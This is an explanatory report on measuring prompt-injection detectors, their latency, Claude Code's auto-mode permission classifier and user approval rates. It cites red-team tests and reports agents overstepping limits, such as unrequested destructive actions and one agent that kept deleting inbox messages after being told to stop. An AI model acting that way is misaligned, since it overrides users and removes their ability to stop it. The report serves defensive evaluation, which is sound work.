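In a May 2026 study, Akinrele and Gowda trained detectors on 694 prompts from three datasets and tested them under four conditions. The first test used other prompts from the same datasets. In the second, the detectors had to tell harmful requests from ordinary instructions, and in the third, injections from NotInject's harmless sentences. The fourth used the Qualifire injection benchmark. They repeated the training on three random samples. The table gives the average TPR at an FPR of 1% for a simple classifier based on word frequencies and for two fine-tuned language models.

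| Detector | Same datasets | Harmful requests | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word frequencies | 27.6% | 11.1% | 23.2% | 3.8% |
| RoBERTa | 55.1% | 43.6% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| DeBERTa | 74.4% | 33.7% | 35.2% | 9.8% |

A different type of detector had the highest macro-F1 in each of the four tests. DeBERTa caught 74% of attacks from familiar datasets but only 10% of those in Qualifire. RoBERTa did better than the word-frequency classifier in three tests but worse on NotInject, where its false alarms on suspicious vocabulary probably forced a very high threshold.

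Several of these figures are rough. The first test has only 40 benign prompts, so a single false alarm gives an FPR of 2.5%, and a rate of 1% can't be measured directly. DeBERTa's 35.2% on the NotInject test has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the three training samples. Detectors trained on so few prompts may also transfer worse than commercial ones. Still, the drop on Qualifire is too large and consistent for these problems to explain.

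Akinrele and Gowda also ran ProtectAI v2, a released product, without retraining it. At an FPR of 1%, it caught no attacks on the test with NotInject, but on Qualifire it caught more than the two leading detectors they compared it with. Its performance therefore depended on the test, as did that of the detectors they had trained.

### The same web pages in different formats

When a detector's score differs between two benchmarks, the attacks, the surrounding text and the format may all have changed. Chen and colleagues designed *BrowseSafe++* to separate these factors. Each attacked web page has a control, the same page without the injection, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the topic or the website. Every page comes as HTML, as Markdown, as an accessibility tree (a simplified outline of the page's text and controls) and as a screenshot. The pages cover twelve types of website and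 many languages.

The table shows results for their own detector and four general-purpose models used as judges. The TPRs follow from the published accuracy and FPR.

| Detector | TPR on HTML | FPR on HTML | TPR on Markdown | FPR on Markdown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 94% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 97% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% | 97% | 21.2% |
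| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 22.7% | 98% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% | 78% | 3.8% |

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognise nearly all the injections but flag 14–23% of the harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flags only about 4% of the harmless pages but misses about a fifth of the injections. In the worked example, an FPR of 21% would mean about 21,000 false alarms a day. The harmless pages come from places where attackers had planted text, so the FPR might be lower on ordinary pages. Each judge gives a yes-or-no answer, which fixes its operating point, so the table can't show which judge would catch the most attacks at an FPR of 1%.

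BrowseSafe-Guard looks far better, but it has the same advantage that PIGuard had on BIPIA. Chen and colleagues trained it on 29,500 pairs of pages from the benchmark and tested it on another 9,175 pairs built by the same process. The judges received only a prompt. The result shows how well a small detector can perform on familiar material. Testing it on AgentDojo or τ-bench would show how much of that performance carries over to other material.

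In Liu's study, changing the format altered the rankings less than changing the benchmark did. For the sixteen general-purpose models and commercial detectors, the rank correlation between F1 scores on HTML and Markdown is 0.82 when refusals count as flags. Much of that agreement comes from the wide gap between strong and weak models. Among the eight with the best HTML scores, the correlation is only 0.36. For example, GPT-5.5 scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML but lower on Markdown.

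Using screenshots instead of accessibility trees lowered F1 more for some models than for others. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.38, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell from 0.83 to 0.79.

A model can also catch different attacks in different formats. GPT-OSS, an open model, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best text format and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three text formats counted as a detection. But checking all three would give the model three chances to raise a false alarm on each harmless page.

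### Where the studies agree

ProtectAI v2 appears in several of these studies and in Rai's test on retrieved documents. The table shows its results at the threshold each study used, not adjusted to equalise the FPR.

| Test | Attacks flagged | Benign items flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retrieved documents (Rai) | 89% | 7% |
| AgentDojo tool outputs (Liu) | 58.6% | 20.0% |
| BIPIA (Liu) | 9.0% | 12.6% |
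| Indirect injections (Fomin) | 8.0% | 4.2% |

On BIPIA, the detector flagged a larger share of benign items than of attacks. A buyer might choose it based on the first row alone but would reject it based on the third alone.

Liu, Fomin, and Akinrele and Gowda all found that detectors do worse on material unlike their training data. Liu compared finished products, so his results are the closest to the choice a buyer faces, but he couldn't control how the products were trained. Fomin controlled the training but used mostly prompts and measured mainly AUROC and accuracy. Akinrele and Gowda changed the attacks and the harmless text together, so one can't tell from their results which change caused a particular drop. Their study also shares several datasets with Fomin's, so the two aren't fully independent. Chen and colleagues held the page and the attack constant and found that the format alone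 can change which of two strong models does better.

The company in the worked example could avoid much of this uncertainty by applying Liu's method to its own assistant. In a test copy of its systems, it could replay completed tasks, plant attacks wherever an outsider could write, and label the outputs by comparing the runs with and without them. If it trained its own detector, it could also exclude all of one tool's outputs from the training data and test on those. That would give it some idea of how the detector would perform on a new tool's outputs.

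## How much delay does a detector add, and how is it measured?

When the company in the worked example replays its tasks to measure error rates, it can also time the detector. Each task has 20 tool outputs. If the agent waits for a verdict on each output before continuing, a check that takes 100 milliseconds adds 2 seconds to the task, and a check that takes 1.5 seconds adds 30 seconds.

A company can also work backwards from a latency budget, dividing the delay it will accept per task by the number of checks. If it allows 5 seconds per task, each of the 20 checks can take 250 ms on average. Screening the agent's actions as well leaves less time for each check. OpenAI's guardrail, for example, runs before each tool call and again on the output, so a task with 20 tool calls needs 40 checks. At 1.5 seconds each, they would add a minute.

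### Latency, throughput and percentiles

Latency is the time between sending an item to the detector and receiving the verdict. Throughput is the number of items the detector can process in a given time. A graphics processor that takes 320 ms to check a batch of 32 items has a throughput of 100 items a second, but each item waits at least 320 ms. Dividing 320 ms by 32 gives the average processor time per item, 10 ms, and reporting that figure as latency would understate the delay.

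The company's 100,000 outputs a day average only 1.2 a second, so most detectors could keep up outside busy periods, and its main concern is latency.

Latency varies from check to check, so testers report percentiles. Half of checks finish within the 50th-percentile latency (P50, the median), 95% within P95 and 99% within P99.

The mean can hide long waits. Suppose that 97 of every 100 checks take 50 ms and the other three take 5 seconds. The mean is about 200 ms, although no check takes close to 200 ms. The median and the P95 are both 50 ms, but the P99 is 5 seconds. Each task has 20 checks, so if slow checks occur independently, 46% of tasks will include at least one.

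The mean is still useful because, unlike a percentile, it can be added across checks. Twenty checks with a mean of 200 ms add 4 seconds to the average task. Multiplying the median by twenty would give 1 second, which is too low, and multiplying the P99 by twenty would give 100 seconds, which almost no task would reach. To find the P95 for a whole task, the company has to time whole tasks.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the latency of AdvGuard, a detector that looks for users trying to extract an application's hidden instructions. Over 1,000 consecutive queries, the mean was 33 ms, the P95 was 54.7 ms and the P99 was 98.9 ms. About 99% of checks therefore finished within a tenth of a second, while the slowest 1% took roughly three times the mean or longer. The P99 is a rough estimate because it depends on the ten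 or so slowest queries.

AdvGuard processed 21.9 queries a second, compared with 35–39 for two simpler detectors, PromptGuard and LLM Guard. At its measured latency of 33 ms per query, AdvGuard should process about 30 a second if it handles one query at a time. The lower measured rate suggests that it does some work between queries that the latency measurement doesn't include.

### What a delay figure needs to state

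A latency figure means little without the test conditions. Testers should name the hardware, since the same model can run many times faster on a better processor. They should also say whether they ran the model a few times before timing it, because the first request after a restart is often much slower.

Delay also depends on input length. Delaunay timed injection detectors on texts of 8 to 45 words, while Nayan and colleagues used a length of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The company could not tell from either result how long a detector needs for a 20-page manual. If a detector splits long texts, the report should describe the method. DeFuse divides a 2,000-word document into 402 windows. Checking them one after another at 20 ms each would take 8 seconds, while checking them in batches of 50 at 60 ms per batch would take about half a second.

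Network time can exceed the detector's own running time when the detector is a remote service. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared jailbreak defences run on the researchers' own server with LlamaGuard models reached through an outside service. The LlamaGuard models added 33–50% to the response time, but that figure reflects the speed of the connection and the service's hardware as well as the speed of the models.

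Most testers send one request at a time, so they can easily overlook the effect of load. On a busy server, requests also wait for each other. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, average latency equals the processing time divided by the share of time the server is idle. A check that takes 50 ms on an idle server takes 100 ms on average when the server is busy half the time, and 500 ms when it is busy 90% of the time. Yin and colleagues sent one request at a time, so their results don't include this waiting time. They also timed only five harmless and five harmful prompts, three times each, which is too few to estimate a P95.

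Testers who report a delay should state which items they timed. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so the delay users experience is mostly the delay on harmless items.

### An average that leaves out ordinary users

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, May 2026) reports a large time saving that applies only to attacks. The safeguard is for jailbreaks. A very small "draft" model writes 20 responses to the user's prompt, and a classifier labels each one. If more than 15% are labeled unsafe, the system refuses the prompt without passing it to the main model.

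The paper compares this design with a guard that reads only the prompt and with one that waits for the main model's response and reads it along with the prompt. The guard that reads only the prompt took 0.3–0.4 seconds, and the draft-model safeguard took 0.4–1.4 seconds. The guard that reads the response took up to 8.8 seconds with one main model and over 334 seconds with another. With Llama 3 as the main model, the draft-model safeguard took 97% less time than the guard that reads the response.

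The definition of the measure explains much of this difference:

prompt-to-response time = total time spent on correctly rejected attacks ÷ number of correctly rejected attacks

The draft-model safeguard's 97% advantage is in how quickly an attacker receives a refusal. The guard that reads the response is slow by this measure because the main model has to write a whole answer before the guard can reject it. A user with a harmless prompt needs that answer anyway, so the guard adds only the time it takes to read the prompt and the answer. The draft-model safeguard adds the time it takes to write and classify 20 drafts before the main model starts, so it could be slower for ordinary users despite its advantage on attacks. It does save the provider computing time on each rejected attack, but attacks are rare.

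The abstract also gives a latency increase of 0.59% for harmless prompts. The formula above can't produce that figure because it doesn't cover harmless prompts. The percentage may look small because the main model was slow. With Llama 3, the guard that reads the response took 101.6 seconds to reject one type of attack, and most of that time probably went on writing the answer. If harmless prompts took about as long, 0.59% would be about 0.6 seconds. That delay would add 12% to an answer that takes 5 seconds, so a report should give the delay in seconds as well as a percentage.

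### How long classifiers and judges take

Small classifiers take tens of milliseconds, and judges that write out an answer usually take a second or more. Delaunay compared two ways of getting an answer from the same model, Gemma4-8B. Having the model write a structured answer took 770–1,133 ms, while reading its probabilities for a single token took 74 ms, so most of the judge's time had gone on writing. The single-token method also changed accuracy, raising it from 54% to 81% on one language task and lowering it from 85% to 69% on another.

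Some of the decision models in the same study, which never write text, were faster still. The smallest took 19 ms but caught only 9.6% of the injection attacks at its default threshold. A model from the same family with 4 billion parameters took 48 ms and separated attacks from harmless questions almost perfectly. Size is only a rough guide to speed. Two models with 9 billion parameters took 64 ms and 250 ms on the same set of tasks. A model with 27 billion parameters took 828 ms on the injection test.

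OpenAI's guardrail documentation gives the median and P95 delay for six judges. The last column of the table shows the median multiplied by 20, which is a rough estimate of the delay per task for the company in the worked example.

| Judge | Median | P95 | Recall at 1% FPR | Delay for 20 checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2 s | 2.5 s | 0% | 23 s |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.5 s | 2.6 s | 98.6% | 30 s |
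| GPT-4.1 | 1.7 s | 2.3 s | 99.8% | 35 s |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 s | 6.7 s | 99.8% | 80 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.9 s | 9.0 s | 99.8% | 118 s |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.9 s | 10.1 s | 99.6% | 118 s |

GPT-4.1 matches GPT-5's recall in less than half the time. Its median delay is higher than GPT-4.1 mini's, but its P95 is lower, so it might suit a product where occasional long waits are unacceptable. The two smallest GPT-5 models are slower than GPT-5, perhaps because they generate more reasoning before the final answer.

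These figures date from 2025, and OpenAI has released faster and more capable models since. The documentation doesn't state the input length, the load or whether the times include network delay, so the comparison between judges is more useful than the absolute times.

### Running the check in parallel or afterwards

The agent doesn't have to stop and wait for every verdict. Yin and colleagues send each prompt to the main model and to their defence at the same time, then hold the answer back until the defence has finished. The added delay is then roughly:

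added delay = check time − time the main model needs anyway (or zero, if the check finishes first)

Their defence, which makes several calls to a 72-billion-parameter model, added 5% to the total response time. SmoothLLM, a defence that runs the main model on several altered copies of the prompt, added over 1,300%.

The 5% measures the time until the user has the complete answer. Many chat products show an answer word by word as the model writes it, but this design shows nothing until the verdict arrives. If the first word would have appeared after half a second and the check takes 3 seconds, the user waits an extra 2.5 seconds to see anything, even if the complete answer arrives no later.

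Similarly, an agent can read a tool output and plan its next action while the detector checks that output, but carry out the action only after the verdict arrives. If planning takes 2 seconds, a 1.5-second check adds no delay, while a 5.9-second check adds 3.9 seconds per step, or 78 seconds over 20 steps.

| When the check runs | Delay per task with a 1.5-second check | What a flag can still prevent |
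|---|---:|---|
| Before the agent reads the output | 30 s | The agent reading the injection |
| While the agent plans, with the action on hold | None | Any action based on the injection |
| After the agent has acted | None | Later actions only |

Parallel checking gives up some protection, because the agent has already read the injection by the time the detector flags it. The system then has to discard the plan and restart the agent from before it read the text. If the system only blocks the next action, the injection stays in the agent's context and can influence later actions.

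Checking after the action adds no delay, but it can't undo an email that the agent has already sent. It is more useful where people can reverse the action, such as an edit to a document with a saved history, or where the company mainly wants to know that somebody is attacking it. The company could also let the agent carry out reversible actions immediately but make it wait for all outstanding verdicts before it sends, pays or deletes anything.

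### Timeouts change the error rates

Most systems set a timeout, the longest they will wait for a verdict. When it expires, the system either lets the item through (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed). Either choice changes the error rates that users experience, even though the detector is the same.

If a share *q* of items times out, independently of what the detector would have decided, then:

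- when the system lets them through, TPR = (1 − *q*) × original TPR, and the FPR falls in the same proportion;
- when the system blocks them, FPR = *q* + (1 − *q*) × original FPR, and the TPR rises by the same rule.

Suppose the company sets its timeout at the detector's P95 latency, so that 5% of checks expire. For GPT-4.1 mini in OpenAI's table, the timeout would be about 2.6 seconds. The table below uses the detector from the worked example, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, and treats false alarms as independent.

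| Timeout policy | TPR | FPR | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No timeout | 80% | 1% | 18% |
| Let the item through | 76% | 0.95% | 17% |
| Block the item | 81% | 5.95% | 71% |

Blocking items that time out is far more disruptive because nearly all of them are harmless. It would raise the company's false alarms from about 1,000 a day to 5,950.

Letting timed-out items through lowers the TPR only slightly in this table, but that result assumes that attacks are no more likely to time out than other items. Long documents take longer to check. If injections tend to appear in long documents and 30% of injections time out, the TPR falls to 56%, even if only 5% of all traffic times out. Load also matters, since a detector that rarely times out in a quiet test may often do so in the busiest hour. Testers should therefore apply the product's real timeout during the test and report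 the share of expired checks separately for attacks and harmless items.

### Two-stage detectors

A two-stage detector saves time by running a slow check only on the items that a fast check flags. If the fast check takes t1 and the slow check takes t2, then:

expected time per item = t1 + (share flagged by the fast check × t2)

Suppose a fast check takes 50 ms and flags 5% of outputs, and a slow check that takes 1.5 seconds runs only on those flagged. The expected delay is 50 + 0.05 × 1,500 = 125 ms per output. For a task with 20 outputs, that is 2.5 seconds, compared with 30 seconds if the slow check ran on every output. However, 95% of outputs take 50 ms and the rest take 1,550 ms. If flags are independent, 64% of tasks would include at least one slow check.

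The saving depends on the share of outputs the fast check flags, which can change with the traffic. If customers start reading manuals and the fast check flags 40% of outputs, the expected time rises to 650 ms per output, or 13 seconds per task. The two-stage design would still be faster than running the slow check on every output, as it would be until the fast check flagged about 97% of them.

The final decision is a flag only if both checks flag the item, so the rates multiply:

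final TPR = fast check's TPR × share of its true flags that the slow check confirms

final FPR = fast check's FPR × share of its false alarms that the slow check confirms

If the fast check has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, and the slow check confirms 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false alarms, the final TPR is 85.5% and the final FPR is 0.5%. Developers set a low threshold for the fast check because the slow check never receives the attacks it misses. Testers have to measure the slow check on items the fast check has flagged. Its error rates on ordinary traffic would be misleading, because the harmless items that reach it are the ones that look most like attacks.

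### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode, which the company described in March 2026, uses this design to decide which of Claude Code's actions can go ahead without asking the user. The fast stage answers yes or no with a single token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) reviews the same material and reasons before it decides. Only the last instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the first's computation.

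Auto mode also saves time by running the classifier on only some actions. Tools that only read or search files skip it, and so do edits to files inside the user's project, because users can review and reverse those edits through version control. The classifier checks the remaining actions, such as shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Anthropic tested each stage on three sets of actions.

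| Measure | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| False positives on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the synthetic leaks that the fast stage had caught. Anthropic's post gives no timings, but the reasoning stage runs on roughly 8.5% of ordinary traffic. If the fast stage took 0.3 seconds and the reasoning stage took 3 seconds, the average check would take about 0.56 seconds.

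The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in only 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 9% to 30%. The 5.7% miss rate on synthetic cases is much more precise, at about 4% to 7%, but real mistakes may look different from generated ones. An employee refused each of the 52 actions or somebody flagged it later, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. A classifier may find those harder to catch too.

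In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) without agreeing to a command that overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier performed worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool outputs to its input. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

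None of these figures is a miss rate for prompt injections. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch agents that overreach or make honest mistakes. A separate probe screens tool outputs for injections and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds something suspicious, but the post gives no error rates for the probe.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a later test by the testing company Trajectory Labs did use injections. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even without auto mode's checks, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the result is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of how well the classifier or the probe works.

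### An independent test on ambiguous requests

Auto mode did much worse in a test reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026). The benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target or scope often isn't. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job" when the system also contains similar jobs that belong to other people. The requests cover four kinds of maintenance work and vary in how explicit the instruction is, how many items it could affect and how risky the setting is. For each request, a fixed rule defines which items the agent may change.

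The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unauthorised ones (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%) and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones.

| Actions | Unauthorised | Misses | Authorised | False positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 142 | 81.0% | 111 | 19.8% |
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 70.3% | 69 | 31.9% |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0% |

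Treating the checked actions as independent gives intervals of about 60% to 79% for the miss rate and 22% to 44% for the false positive rate. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because actions from the same request tend to be similar.

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from the exemption for file edits. The test environments kept their lists of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the list instead, and auto mode doesn't check such edits. Tasks that involved deleting old stored files account for 78 of the 115 misses, and 49 of those 78 were file edits. Without these tasks, the overall miss rate would be 64%. In many real projects, editing a local list wouldn't delete anything from the company's storage, so the benchmark may exaggerate how often such edits do harm. It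 still shows that skipping a check to save time can cause misses that the classifier's own error rates don't include.

Differences in the requests explain much of the remaining difference between the two rates. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side, so the classifier had to make fine distinctions nearly every time. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work in which the agent had happened to go too far. Ji and colleagues say that the two rates aren't directly comparable and that theirs doesn't show a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. The labels also add some uncertainty, because Claude Opus judged whether each action was authorised, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

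The classifier blocked 9.2% of authorised actions in low-risk settings (interval 3.0% to 16.9%) and 34.8% in high-risk settings (21.2% to 48.9%), while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. Overall, of 128 tasks, the agent safely completed 32.8% with auto mode and 29.7% without any permission checks, a difference of about four tasks.

### Results after hardening

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026, after tests that included a comparison with human reviewers. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also worked with Anthropic, inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks the classifier missed, and Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

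That result combines attacks Anthropic had seen with others Apollo had withheld. The withheld attacks are better evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks. On those, the hardened classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version also missed 12% of the withheld attacks, the new miss rate would be just under 8%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

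The announcement doesn't give the new FPR, so some of the improvement could come from the classifier blocking more actions overall. The closest figure in the post comes from the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included at least one block. Some of those blocks were presumably correct. But even at the original FPR of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions would have a 10% chance of a false alarm if errors were independent.

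## What do user confirmation rates measure?

Claude Code's auto mode makes decisions that were previously left to users, so the case for it depends on how well users made them. Published figures on this are easy to misread because a "confirmation rate" can mean either how often an agent asks its user to approve an action or how often the user says yes. Neither measures how often users stop a dangerous action.

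### Four quantities

Suppose the company in the worked example runs no detector, and its assistant takes 10,000 actions a day that require the user's confirmation, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Ten of these actions are dangerous because the assistant obeyed each of the day's ten injections. The assistant asks for confirmation before 9,000 of the actions, including nine of the dangerous ones. It also makes 1,000 unnecessary requests, so users receive 10,000 requests in total. They approve 9,700, including six of the nine for dangerous actions.

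| Quantity | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---:|
| Confirmation rate | Share of actions calling for confirmation at which the system asks | 90% |
| Approval rate | Share of requests to which users say yes | 97% |
| Catch rate | Share of dangerous requests that users refuse | 33% |
| Requests per task | Requests divided by tasks | 2 |

Seven dangerous actions go ahead. Users approve six, and the assistant never asks about the other one.

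A user who answers these requests acts as a second detector. Refusing a request corresponds to flagging it, so the catch rate is the user's TPR, and the share of harmless requests the user refuses is the user's FPR. Users here refuse 297 of 9,991 harmless requests, an FPR of about 3%. A catch rate needs an FPR beside it, as a detector's TPR does, because a user who refused every request would catch every attack but get no work done.

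### How often agents ask

OpenAI has published confirmation rates since January 2025, when it released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained the model to ask for confirmation before actions that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The *Operator System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test of this behavior on 607 tasks from 20 categories of risky action. The model asked in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it. In May, OpenAI replaced Operator's model with one based on o3, which asked in 94% of such cases on the same evaluation, including every financial transaction (OpenAI, 2025).

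With about 600 tasks, each of these rates has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the improvement from 92% to 94% could be due to chance. Later cards report the most serious actions separately.

| Model | Published | All risky actions | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | January 2025 | 92% | – | – |
| Operator (o3) | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | – |
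| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | April 2026 | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

The last three rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which retested the older models for comparison. The overall rate has barely changed since Operator, but the test itself may account for some of the remaining failures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes its 91% as an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were not real. It also lists the two Operator models at 90.8% and 92.1%, below the rates OpenAI first published for them, so the company may have changed the tasks or the grading. Differences of two or three points between cards therefore mean little. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 also has a section on confirmations, and buyers should look for the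 card that covers their model.

Confirmation rates don't measure how often an agent asks unnecessarily, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. Its users would soon stop reading the requests. A report should also give the number of unnecessary requests. It should state the policy that defines which actions require confirmation, especially since developers who use GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's API can set their own.

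A confirmation rate measured on ordinary tasks may not hold during an attack. OpenAI reports these figures as protection against the agent's own mistakes. In Operator, the model decides when to ask, so an injection that changes the model's behavior might also stop it from asking. An instruction to ask first can fail even without an attacker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. A company worried about injections should measure the confirmation rate on injected tasks, or have ordinary software outside the model determine when to ask.

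A high confirmation rate also protects users only if they refuse the bad requests. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator's model on 100 typical prompts and found 13 mistakes. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. If the agent asks for confirmation 92% of the time, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes put to them to reduce harmful mistakes by 90%, which is well above measured catch rates.

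### Why an approval rate says little

The approval rate follows from the user's two error rates and the share of requests that are dangerous:

approval rate = 1 − (dangerous share × catch rate) − (harmless share × user's FPR)

When dangerous requests are rare, the catch rate has almost no effect on the confirmation rate. The table shows four invented reviewers who each see one dangerous request in every 1,000.

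| Reviewer | Catch rate | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Catches every danger but is fussy | 100% | 2.9% | 97% |
| Refuses at random | 3% | 3% | 97% |

The approval rates of the perfect reviewer and the careless one differ by a tenth of a percentage point. The fussy reviewer and the random one have the same approval rate, although the fussy reviewer catches every dangerous request and the random one misses nearly all of them.

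Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for Claude Code in March 2026 and a 97% rate in August. The company suspects that many people approve without reading, but careful readers would approve just as often if Claude rarely proposed anything objectionable. The rise could reflect less careful users, better proposals from Claude, or differences in the users and kinds of request that the two figures cover.

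Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude Code presents them for approval. Users don't approve everything, then, and they may well read a plan more closely than a command. However, they might reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because they think it is dangerous. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they deal with permission requests. They recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. Without knowing why users rejected the plans, evaluators can't convert the 39% into a catch rate either.

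Yan's experiment shows how much the approval rate depends on the share of actions that are unrequested. In August 2026, he had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these actions. The other seven were unrequested, such as reading the user's private messages. One group of 34 people approved or refused each action. They refused 60% of the unrequested actions and 6% of the required ones, so they approved about 73% overall. With the same error rates but only one unrequested action in 1,000, they would have approved 94%, which is close to Anthropic's figures.

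Approval rates also leave out every action that the user wasn't asked to approve. By June 2026, half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. A product's approval rate could make its users look careful simply because the least patient ones had turned the prompts off.

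People can also supervise an agent without answering prompts. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) shows that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. Approval rates don't count these interruptions, even though they may stop dangerous actions.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic arranged this for the comparison with human reviewers that it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour mattered.

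Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt never ran a dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands the two disagreed on, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

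| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

Chance can't explain a gap this large. The 95% interval for the testers' catch rate is about 12% to 16%. The classifier's interval would be about 87% to 91% if the commands were independent. It would be wider if the study reused a few commands, because a classifier tends to give the same answer to a repeated command.

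A larger limitation is that the testers may not have behaved like real users. They were paid to finish a task and their own files weren't at risk, so they had less reason to read each confirmation prompt than a developer working on a company's database. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The size of either effect is unknown. The 13.6% catch rate is good evidence that people often approve obviously dangerous commands when they have little at stake, but weaker evidence of how they act when protecting their own work.

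Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that did well in it. The company chose which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and these may resemble the actions it built the classifier to block. The classifier did far worse in Ji and colleagues' test on ambiguous requests. A fairer comparison would include dangerous commands chosen by an outsider, including some that look like a natural next step in the tester's task.

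Each person saw only one planted command. A second might have revealed the study's purpose, and 1,053 people with one command each provide more independent evidence than 100 people with ten each. But with one answer per person, we can't tell whether a few vigilant people caught most of the commands or everyone had a similar small chance of catching one. The difference would matter to a company deciding whether to give high-risk requests to selected reviewers.

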